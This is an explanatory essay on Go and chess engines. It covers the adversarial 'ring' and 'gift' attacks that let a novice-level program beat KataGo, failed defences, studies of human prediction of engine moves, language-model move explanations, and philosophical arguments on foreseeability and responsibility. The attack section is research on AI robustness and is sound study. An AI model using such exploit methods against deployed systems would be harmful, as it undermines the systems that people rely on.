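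Wang and colleagues did not know about the rings either until their attacker exploited them. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but the team knew of nobody who had exploited the fault before. The developers had predicted the type of position in which KataGo would go wrong, but not that a novice-level program could force one in nearly every game.

### A person repeats the attack

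According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), the first person to win with this method was Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and a member of the research team. Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot available there, which belonged to someone else. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo at 100,000 simulations and Leela Zero, a separate Go engine.

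The attacking program itself won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against another engine, ELF OpenGo. It had never trained against either, and its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than theirs. Those rates are low, but a novice-level opponent should never win such games.

A match in July 2026 shows how unusual these results are. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours per game. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes Shin's plan in the second game as cautious. He chose a long, well-known opening sequence that filled much of the board early, then protected the lead of about 17 points that two stones provide. Shin was playing ordinary Go and needed a head start to win. Pelrine could give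 KataGo a much larger head start because the circular attack hardly depends on skill at ordinary Go.

### Three attempted defences

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-picked positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a newer network with a moderate amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 simulations. It still built rings, but in a different part of the board.

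In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go engine around a transformer, in case the fault came from how KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* also gives the result for the December 2023 network at 65,536 simulations.

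| Defended engine | New attack | Engine's simulations | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
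| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer engine | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo made this mistake even though its network received information about which moves the rule forbids.

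Each defence made attacks harder. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against each attacker it trained on, and the separate attacker almost always lost once KataGo searched more. The attackers needed eighteen times as much computing power as the defence. But Tseng and colleagues found a successful attack on every engine, usually with a small fraction of the computing power used to train it. Learning to handle one kind of ring gave the networks little protection against the next, even though the different rings look much alike to a person and are about equally easy for a person to defend against.

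The transformer result also counts against part of Wu's explanation. A transformer can pass information between distant points in a single step, so the fault does not depend on information moving from neighbour to neighbour. The scarcity of rings in self-play remains a likely cause, since the transformer engine learned from self-play too. That cause is also consistent with the change in KataGo's evaluations after Wu added rings to its training.

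The network from May 2024 is the latest that researchers are known to have attacked in this way. KataGo's public training log records stronger networks since then, including a large one added in April 2026, but has no entry on rings. The networks' Elo ratings do not show how well they resist such attacks, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, none of which trained to exploit the others. Judging by the attacks up to 2024, a newer network would probably resist the published attacks but lose fairly often to a new attack trained against it.

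### Is there an equivalent in chess?

Nobody appears to have published a trained opponent that beats Leela or Stockfish while playing weak chess. That is poor evidence that none could exist, since there is little sign that anyone has seriously tried. Wang and colleagues left other games for future work and acknowledged that Go engines might be unusually vulnerable.

The closest work in chess, such as the genetic search by Fluri and colleagues, looks for difficult positions rather than ways to reach them. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) describes a program, trained by reinforcement learning, that composed positions in which Stockfish often needs a long search to find the best line. An opponent would still have to get Stockfish into such a position, and Stockfish could avoid it earlier in the game.

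Chess may also be harder to attack because of its rules. A Go player can fall far behind across most of the board and still win by capturing one huge group, which gives a weak attacker time to prepare. A chess player that far behind usually gets checkmated before such a plan can work. But draws are an easier target, and a program that lost to novices but regularly drew with Leela would be good evidence that Leela has a similar fault.

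People, including Levy in his match against Cray Blitz, exploited the weaknesses of hand-written chess engines long before anyone trained a program to do it. A common method was to lock the pawns together so that neither side could open the position, then prepare an attack that took more moves than the engine could search ahead.

Fortresses cause a similar problem. Suppose White has an extra bishop, but all the pawns are locked and neither the bishop nor White's king can get through. Shannon's formula scores the position at about +3 for White, although it is a draw. Searching ten or twenty half-moves deeper doesn't help, because White still has the extra bishop in every position the search reaches. The search would find the draw only by reaching the 50-move rule, which may be 100 half-moves away. KataGo's search had the same problem with rings, because it mostly reached positions that the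 network misjudged in the same way.

Losing to a stronger opponent does not by itself show that an engine has this kind of weakness. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes two positions, chosen by the commentator Daniel King, that Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation misjudged in a game the engine lost to AlphaZero. Those errors mattered to the result, but AlphaZero had never trained against Stockfish and was the stronger player anyway.

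Both kinds of engine can therefore have faults that a weaker player can exploit repeatedly. The main difference is how people found them. A player who knew that an engine counted material and searched to a limited depth could work out in advance why it would misjudge a fortress. With KataGo, researchers used about 14% as much computing power as its training had before they learned that rings were the problem, and Wu explained why afterwards. Stockfish's developers were still working on the fortress problem in version 18, after the hand-written evaluation was gone.

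## How well people predict, follow and learn from engine moves

To guess an engine's next move, a player can start with the move they would play themselves. Researchers can measure how often that guess would be right, because chess sites publish millions of games and anyone can run an engine on the same positions. Studies of what people learn from an engine's moves and explanations are much smaller.

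### How often players and engines agree

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, counted how often chess programs chose the same move as human players. They used games from Lichess, with about 500,000 positions for each of nine groups of players rated from 1100 to 1900. They left out the first ten half-moves, which many players memorise, and moves made with under 30 seconds left. The table gives each program's result for the group it matched best, which was the 1900 group in every case.

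| Program | Same move as the player |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, 1 half-move deep | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, 5 half-moves deep | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, 15 half-moves deep | 41.1% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on games by 1900-rated players | 52.9% |

Stockfish still had a hand-written evaluation at the time, while Leela's was learned. A 1900-rated player who guessed that the engine would choose their own move would have been right 41% of the time for Stockfish and 46% for Leela. Leela was slightly easier to predict this way, but the difference may not be due to learning, because the two engines also search differently and Stockfish could look only 15 half-moves ahead. Players rated 1900 are well above the Lichess average of about 1500 but far below grandmaster level.

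Weakening an engine did not make its moves more like a person's. Stockfish matched people's moves less often at a depth of 5 than at a depth of 1 or 15, and the strongest versions usually matched even fairly weak players best. All the programs matched people more often when one move was much stronger than the rest, as when a player has to recapture a piece. An engine's move is probably easiest to guess in those positions too.

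### Programs trained to predict people

Maia has the same kind of network as Leela, but it learned from human games instead of self-play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine versions on 12 million games each, one for every rating group, and each version predicted the moves of players near its own level most accurately. Maia plays the move its network gives the highest probability, without searching. Adding a small search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

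*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a program that predicted the moves of players rated 2300 and above better with search than without it.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compared several programs that predict people's moves, using 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. Maia predicted 51.6% of the moves, Maia-2 52.0%, Allie 55.9% and their own Maia-3 57.1%. They also used Maia-3's network design in Leela, which gained more than 100 Elo points and beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The same design can therefore produce a program that imitates people well or one of the strongest engines, depending on which games it learns from and whether it searches.

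Predicting a person's move takes information that has no bearing on which move is best. Maia-3 receives both players' ratings and the previous seven positions, and the earlier positions improve its accuracy substantially, perhaps because people stick to their plans. *Otter* (2026) describes a much smaller program that also uses the game's history and the clock. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), a program that took the clock into account beat Maia-3 by 1.3 percentage points overall and by 4.9 when players were in severe time trouble. Shuffling the time data eliminated 4.3 of those 4.9 points. According to *Matilda* (2026), training Maia further on one person's games can add another 4 or 5 points, but only with at least 5,000 games.

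No program could predict every move correctly, because people choose different moves in the same position. If 60% of players choose one move and 40% choose another, even a perfect predictor is right only 60% of the time. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the usual measure for ignoring this variation. *UniMaia* (2026) also reports the average probability that a program gives to the move the person played. In the 60–40 example, a predictor with exactly the right probabilities would score 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% on that measure.

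### An experiment that would compare the two kinds of engine

The players in these studies were trying to win, not to predict an engine's moves. Someone who knows an engine well might predict its moves far more often than 41% or 46% of the time. Kasparov relied on such knowledge when he expected Deep Blue to take his pawns. The studies therefore don't show whether players find hand-written or learned engines more predictable.

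Stockfish 15.1 would suit a direct test because it contains both a hand-written and a neural-network evaluation. Researchers could set the two versions to equal strength, run them on a single thread so that their moves repeat, and show players new positions from ordinary games. Each player would first write down their own choice and then the move they expect from the engine. How much more often the second answer matches the engine's move would show how much the player knows about the engine. Players would also need practice with feedback, since the main difference may be in how quickly they learn to predict each version. Another group could see the individual terms of the hand-written evaluation, to test whether reading them helps.

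Such a test would not have to be very large. It would need about 1,500 guesses for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 41% and 46%, or somewhat more because guesses by the same player are correlated.

### Moves that a weaker partner cannot use

Chess players often copy a move that an engine recommends and then do not know how to continue. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, studied this problem by teaming a strong program with a weak one, which was always a version of Maia that imitates 1100-rated players.

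Hamade and colleagues tested teams that each paired a strong engine with a weaker one, Maia, with a coin toss before each move deciding which partner would play it. They built a strong engine that considered who might make the next two moves. Its team scored 66.5% against a team led by Leela, although it scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Leela's Maia partner gave up an average of 4.2 percentage points of winning chances per move, compared with 3.4 for the Maia on the other team.

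In a second experiment, the strong partner chose which type of piece to move and Maia chose the move. A program that searched using only Maia's network scored about 60% against Leela's team, although it scored 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess.

A move can therefore be excellent for Leela but a poor choice for a partner who has to continue the game. But the partners were programs, so we don't know whether people would benefit as much. The new strong partners also had a model of Maia, which Leela lacked. Hamade and colleagues did not test an engine with a hand-written evaluation.

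### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for concepts that people could already name.

They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position they compared the line that AlphaZero's search chose with weaker lines it had considered. They represented a concept as a list of numbers $\mathbf{v}$, found by solving

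$$\min \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-}\ \text{ for every step } t.$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t^{+}$ is the network's activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $\mathbf{z}_t^{-}$ is its activations after $t$ moves of a rejected line. The concept is a pattern that is at least as strong after each move of the chosen line as after the same number of moves of the rejected line. For plans that prevent something, the inequality reverses. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in $\mathbf{v}$ keeps the pattern simple.

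Schut and colleagues tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in that concept's positions. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped that version in new positions, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

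A preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published results do not identify the players.

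| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which in one line makes a queen sacrifice work, though the retreat seems to waste time. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's analysis. The same player went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

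The scores suggest that the grandmasters learned something, but not necessarily the concepts. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a player may look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players this experienced are less susceptible to it. A control group that studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions could have tested this. The team used such a control for the student program, but not for the grandmasters. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, though the researchers divided the puzzles at random.

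The statistics are also weaker than they look. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for that mixture of gains and losses. The gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. The 13 results also come from only four people, and Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

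Counting only AlphaZero's move as correct may also have hidden some learning, because grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move in their notes and then chose another. Even so, four of the best players in the world disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the final puzzles. The team had chosen difficult positions, so disagreement is probably less common in ordinary games.

### Highlighting the pieces behind a move

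A *saliency map* highlights the parts of a position that matter most to a program's choice. To make one for chess, researchers can remove each piece in turn and record how the engine's scores change. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, tried to highlight only pieces that affect the chosen move in particular. They converted the scores of all legal moves into shares that add up to 1 and calculated a piece's importance as

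$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}, \qquad K=\frac{1}{1+D}.$$

$\Delta p$ is how much the chosen move's share falls when the piece is removed, and $D$ measures how much the other moves' shares change relative to each other. Suppose that removing a knight lowers the chosen move's share from 0.7 to 0.2 and leaves the other moves' shares unchanged relative to each other. Then $\Delta p$ is 0.5, $D$ is 0, $K$ is 1 and $S$ is 0.67. If $D$ were 3 instead, $K$ would be 0.25 and $S$ would be 0.33.

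Puri and colleagues used maps of Stockfish's moves in an experiment with 40 players rated 1600 to 2000. The players solved 15 puzzles, some without a map and some with one of three kinds of map.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| Puri and colleagues' method | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' method | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

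Players did better with the new maps than with no map, and worse with either of the two older kinds. The paper's text describes Iyer's maps as marginally better than none, which contradicts its figures.

The study clearly shows that a misleading map can do harm, but it is weaker evidence that a good map helps people understand Stockfish. The map highlighted the pieces involved in the engine's move, so it hinted at the solution. To test understanding better, researchers could take the map away and ask players to predict Stockfish's moves in new positions. They could run this test with either hand-written or learned evaluation, because the mapping method needs only an engine's scores.

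### Explanations in words

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes Queen, a Princeton University program that connects one of Leela's networks to a small language model. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen first trained the connection with questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a square. They then taught Queen the format using 15,000 positions with explanations by GPT-5.6-Sol, a much larger model.

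Seven rounds of further training followed. In each round, Queen explained the positions after three promising moves, and another language model combined those explanations into one for the original position. Queen trained on the combined explanation only if Stockfish confirmed that its recommended line was no worse than before. This resembles AlphaZero's training, with written analysis in place of visit counts. Queen's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on the Lichess scale, close to the median grandmaster's 2730, although each estimate comes from only 32 games.

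Bhaskar and colleagues tested the explanations in three ways:

- The recommended move. It was not a serious mistake in 97.1% of ordinary positions and 91.6% of puzzles.
- The predicted line. It contained no serious mistake in 66.6% of ordinary positions and 68.8% of puzzles.
- The prose. GPT-5.6-Sol gave it 4.45 out of 5 for fluency but only 2.76 for using chess ideas correctly and not inventing things. It gave its own explanations 3.61 on the second measure, so the grader was also a competitor.

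These tests can show that an explanation recommends a good move and reads well, but not that the stated reason led Queen to choose the move. Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether Queen copies Leela's choice and adds a justification afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves, Queen chose Leela's move only 46.2% of the time. This makes simple copying unlikely, but Queen's stated reason could still differ from its actual one. Because the two often choose differently, Queen's text is also an unreliable guide to why Leela would choose a move.

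The paper's main text reports no experiment with human readers and no direct test of the stated reasons. In one example, Queen recommends promoting a pawn because Black can then capture a rook. Researchers could test this explanation by changing the position so that the capture is impossible. If Queen still promoted the pawn and gave a new reason, the first explanation would be doubtful. They could also alter the activations for the rook's square, as Jenner and colleagues did for other squares in Leela's network.

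A fluent explanation of a move can miss its point. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) gives an example in which Black checks with the queen, forcing White's king to move. Black can then sacrifice a rook with check, which opens a diagonal to White's undefended queen. One commentary correctly called the queen check strong and praised Black's attack on the king, but didn't mention that the check wins White's queen.

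Readers' satisfaction is not a reliable test of an explanation either. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught chess tactics to paid online workers, who received no explanations, empty ones or useful ones. One empty explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", while a useful one was that a pawn attacked the king and a rook together. They conclude that most explanations increase satisfaction, whatever their quality, so they also tested participants on new puzzles without explanations. A similar experiment could test whether readers can predict Queen's next moves.

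Bhaskar and colleagues trained another version of Queen on simple explanations built from the terms of Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation, instead of explanations from GPT-5.6-Sol. After the same number of rounds, this version had a rating of 2497, compared with 2346 for the original. These ratings measure playing strength, so they don't show which version explained its moves better.

### Equal for engines, unequal for people

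An engine's score can also mislead people about who is likely to win. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 0.1 pawns of zero. Lichess players reached these positions about 16 million times in October 2025. For each position, Park compared White's actual results with the results expected from the players' ratings.

Some positions favoured White and others Black, typically by about 2 percentage points, which is roughly the effect of a 13-point Elo lead. To check that these differences were not chance, Park divided the accounts into two groups and compared each position with others from the same opening. On average, a difference found in one group was 0.69 times as large in the other. For example, if White scored 3 points better in a position than in the rest of its opening in the first group, White's expected advantage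 in the second was about 2 points. The pattern also appeared in games from June 2026. The side that did worse tended to spend longer thinking.

One side's moves may be harder to find, which an engine's score does not take into account. But players choose their openings, and those who choose a line may understand it better than other players with the same rating. Park does not claim that the positions themselves cause the difference, and plans an experiment that assigns players to positions at random.

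## Arguments about prediction and responsibility

Since the 1950s, philosophers and computer scientists have used chess and checkers programs to argue about machines whose choices their makers cannot foresee. They disagree about what an observer can still expect from such a machine and who should be held responsible for what it does. Most of these arguments are older than AlphaZero, so AlphaZero and other later engines can be used to test them.

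### Expecting a win without knowing the moves

In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what people can mean by calling Kasparov a strong player if they cannot predict his moves. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. An onlooker who knows little chess would guess either player's next move by looking for the best one, and so would make the same guess for both. But the onlooker can still predict that Kasparov will probably win.

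Yudkowsky compares this to a ride to the airport with a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. That confidence depends on three premises:

- The goal is known. The friend wants to reach the airport, and Kasparov wants to win.
- The friend or player plans well enough to reach it.
- The friend knows the city, or the player knows the game, well enough for the plan to work.

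Readers debated the argument in the comments under *Belief in Intelligence*. One objected that nobody can predict a pinball's path, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another answered that gravity never makes water "flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later". Kasparov can do the equivalent by giving up a queen to force mate. A third compared Kasparov to a thermostat set to 20°C, which nobody finds mysterious even though anyone can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

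None of the premises depends on how the player became strong, so the argument applies to hand-written engines as well as learned ones. Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to found, uses Deep Blue as an example of "Vingean uncertainty", its term for being unable to predict the exact actions of a smarter agent. Knowing that an engine's moves are unpredictable but its wins are predictable is not enough to tell whether a person wrote its evaluation.

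The argument is much less reliable for predicting rare failures, because observers usually judge an engine's ability by its record. Suppose a fault makes an engine lose one game in a thousand. The chance that 1,000 games include no such loss is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so testers could easily miss the fault. It hardly affects a forecast for an ordinary game, but it matters a great deal if an opponent can trigger it on purpose. KataGo's goal was known and its record was better than any human's, so an observer would have been almost certain that it would beat a novice. Yet the novice-level attacker described earlier beat it in most games. The premise about ability was false for that opponent, and observers could not have learned this from KataGo's rating.

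Yudkowsky's argument also covers only the outcome of a game, so someone who correctly expected Leela to win would have had no warning that it might give away several pieces first.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can produce things nobody put into them, contrary to the common view. He wrote that the simplest game programs give fixed weights to factors such as pieces and mobility, and that their opponents find them rigid. A learning program periodically stops playing to work out which weights would have best fitted its past wins. Checkers programs of this kind could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours, and Wiener concluded that they had escaped their makers' "completely effective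 control".

*Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, a history of early machine learning, reports that Oliver Selfridge argued as early as 1955 that programs might make good decisions even if their programmers did not adequately understand those decisions.

Wiener accepted that people may in principle eventually understand any machine they build. His main concern was that if the machine works much faster than they do, they may understand it only after it has done damage. He thought this especially dangerous when the programmed aim differs from what people want. A factory programmed to maximise output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles it couldn't sell, and a machine trained on war games could sacrifice the country's survival to win "a nominal victory on points".

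Samuel replied in *Science* four months later. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, except for an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out that has not been put in. He argued that whatever intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. Samuel also told *Fortune* that his checkers program beat him only through memory, accuracy and speed, not through any knowledge unavailable to people. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports that Samuel expected the same of a championship chess program.

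Much of this is compatible with what Wiener wrote, because Samuel's claim was about where a machine's aims come from and Wiener's was about whether people can foresee its actions in time. A move can follow entirely from a programmer's instructions and still surprise the programmer, just as a theorem can follow from axioms that mathematicians accepted centuries before they found it. Samuel had given his program a list of terms without knowing their correct weights, or even whether each should count for or against a player.

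Later engines have supported Wiener's argument about the limits of foresight. Deep Blue's builders set most of its weights by hand but could see only one line of its search, so an engine can exceed its makers' understanding without learning. Wiener also expected learning programs to stop falling for old tricks, but the Go program KataGo fell for the same trick repeatedly because its released network did not learn from one game to the next.

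Samuel's account correctly explains some of Leela's strangest behaviour, such as its long wins, which follow from an objective that people chose. It works less well for the puzzles in which Leela's last layers override a winning sacrifice. No programmer intended those errors, and the training objective favours the right move. Samuel could call them malfunctions, but there were thousands of them, and nobody could correct them the way Hoane fixed Deep Blue's time-control bug, by repairing a line of code.

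His prediction about chess champions fits Deep Blue much better than AlphaZero. AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than Stockfish, so it did not win by speed. Four grandmasters also learned from AlphaZero's puzzles in a study, which is some evidence that AlphaZero used ideas unfamiliar to the best human players. Samuel had told *Fortune* that instructing a machine to be intelligent seems to take a higher order of understanding than the intelligence being simulated. AlphaZero's designers needed to understand learning and search, but they did not need to understand chess better than AlphaZero would.

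Samuel allowed for one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. According to Burck, he thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody knew how to connect the artificial neurons. Training now sets the connections in engines' networks without anyone knowing in advance what they should be. This removes his reason for thinking such a machine unlikely, but it does not prove him wrong, since the networks are not copies of a brain.

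In *Higher Games*, published in MIT Technology Review, the philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different objection to Samuel's view. He agreed that Deep Blue's designers had done much of its analytical work in advance, but noted that Kasparov had also benefited from hundreds of thousands of person-years of chess exploration, passed on by players, coaches and books. If moves belonged to whoever supplied the knowledge behind them, some of Kasparov's moves would belong to his teachers.

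In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) looked back on Wiener's fears and called them "largely unjustified". Chess engines have done little harm, but they are poor evidence against Wiener's warning about disasters because they can only choose moves.

### A queen that comes out early

An engine can also have a predictable habit that no one wrote into it. Dennett described a designer who criticised a rival's chess program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to spend the game chasing that queen. But nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

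Shannon's formula shows how this can happen. After both sides move their king's pawns two squares (1.e4 e5), White can move the queen to h5 or a knight to f3. Neither move changes the material or weakens a pawn, so only mobility changes the score, by 0.1 per legal move.

| White's second move | White's legal moves | Black's legal moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to h5 | 39 | 26 | +1.3 |
| Knight to f3 | 27 | 29 | −0.2 |

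The formula scores the queen move 1.5 pawns higher. Nobody wrote a term for early queen moves, but the formula counts mobility, and a queen on an open board has many squares to go to. If a programmer leaves queen moves out of the mobility count, the scores become +0.4 and +0.1, a gap of 0.3. A full program would also search Black's replies, but a short search may not stop it from bringing the queen out early, because the queen on h5 attacks an undefended pawn.

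*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) quotes Dennett's story and suggests several other ways a program might develop the habit of moving its queen early. A program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move. If its evaluation rewards aggression too heavily for the opening, few early moves will be acceptable, and it will keep turning to the queen. Or the program might fight for the centre so clumsily that good opponents can attack its knights, leaving a queen move as the only defence. Cummins remarks that the early queen move is then really the opponent's goal.

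These explanations predict the same behaviour against good players, but experiments could distinguish them. If the cause is the order in which the program considers its pieces, changing that order should reduce the habit. If opponents provoke the habit, the queen should stay on its starting square more often against players too weak to attack the knights.

Cummins also considers a program that does contain an instruction to bring its queen out early. He argues that even this program doesn't believe it should do so, because it carries out the instruction without representing it as something it could reason about or check against evidence. In his view, the programmer has the belief. We can predict the queen's moves without deciding what counts as a belief, but Cummins's distinction matters for explaining them. "It thinks it should get its queen out early" describes a pattern in the program's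 play without identifying its cause.

The same caution applies to the "preference for safety" in Leela's last layers. Researchers tested for this preference by changing the network's activations. Without that test, the phrase would only summarize how Leela plays.

### Who answers for a learned move?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that learning machines create a moral problem as well as a practical one. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes how it will behave. An operator who uses the machine as described takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible.

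A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The operator did not cause the delay, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such actions to fairly take responsibility for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, his argument is that the less people can directly control or intervene in a technology's behaviour, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

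Among chess engines, KnightCap is the closest match to Matthias's elevator because it adjusted its weights as it played on a public server. Leela and Stockfish do not learn new network weights while people use them, although Stockfish adjusts some evaluations during a search by following written rules. The developers of Leela and Stockfish can therefore test the exact network that users will receive, which the elevator's manufacturer cannot do.

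Matthias also contrasts neural networks with older, symbolic programs, whose knowledge people can inspect and correct at any time. He calls a neural network a black box because nobody can inspect the information stored in it or see what is missing. Research on Leela has weakened that claim, though only for some features and kinds of position. He also overstates how easily people can find errors in hand-written programs. Deep Blue's builders could read its pawn-shelter weights but didn't notice that they were too low.

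A more basic reply is that people can be responsible for their choices in making a machine, even if they cannot predict each of its actions. The developers of a learned engine choose:

- the objective, such as giving every win the same value;
- the data, such as Leela's decision to train some networks on other networks' games;
- the tests, including which opponents and positions to use;
- the release, including what to tell users about known faults.

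Matthias accepts part of this in a footnote, where he says that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling the elevators if the manual does not properly warn of the dangers. He treats this as a separate question from who is responsible for the particular delay. But for many purposes it is more useful to examine the choice to sell, since that is where someone could have acted differently.

He illustrates this with a program that diagnoses lung cancer. Its designers make it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also makes it raise more false alarms. Whoever decided how many false alarms were acceptable can reasonably be asked to defend that decision, even though nobody can foresee which healthy patients will receive one.

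Whether a developer could have foreseen a fault also depends on how hard anyone looked for it. Before 2022, KataGo's developers could fairly have said that they didn't know about its trouble with rings. Researchers then found the fault using a fraction of the computing power used to train KataGo. A developer who now released a Go engine without testing for rings could not fairly say the same. It is less clear whether ignorance would excuse a developer who missed a new kind of attack, since nobody can test for everything and people could disagree about how much searching is enough.

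The reply does not close the gap completely. Responsibility is also hard to divide when many people contribute. Volunteers supply Leela's training games, Stockfish's network learns from Leela's scores, and other volunteers run the tests. Usually no one person chose the combination that produced a particular mistake. In *From coder to creator* (2009), Matthias later proposed five criteria for purely legal responsibility and suggested that a form of "quasi-responsibility" for machines might help. The Irish Times (2023) reports his more recent view that closing the gap means tackling makers such as Google and Apple.

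### One sacrifice in three engines

Suppose three engines each give up a bishop for a pawn by capturing on h7, next to Black's castled king. One has a hand-written evaluation, like Deep Blue's, and the others are Leela and Stockfish 19. White is now two pawns behind by Shannon's count. Someone asks each engine's makers why it played the move.

| Kind of answer | Hand-written engine | Leela | Stockfish 19 |
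|---|---|---|---|
| Term | King safety outweighs the lost material | None | None |
| Search line | The expected line and its final score | Visits and average value for each move | The expected line and its final score |
| Weights | Numbers attached to named terms | Numbers without stated meanings | Numbers without stated meanings |
| Training data | None, unless a program tuned the weights | Games between Leela networks | Positions scored by Leela |
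| Objective | Reach the highest score that Black cannot prevent | In training, predict results and imitate the search | In training, match Leela's scores; in play, reach the highest score |

If the sacrifice forces checkmate, the search line is enough for all three, because a reviewer can play through Black's defences and confirm that each one loses. The engine's evaluation of quiet positions then hardly matters. The three differ when White gets a dangerous attack but no forced win.

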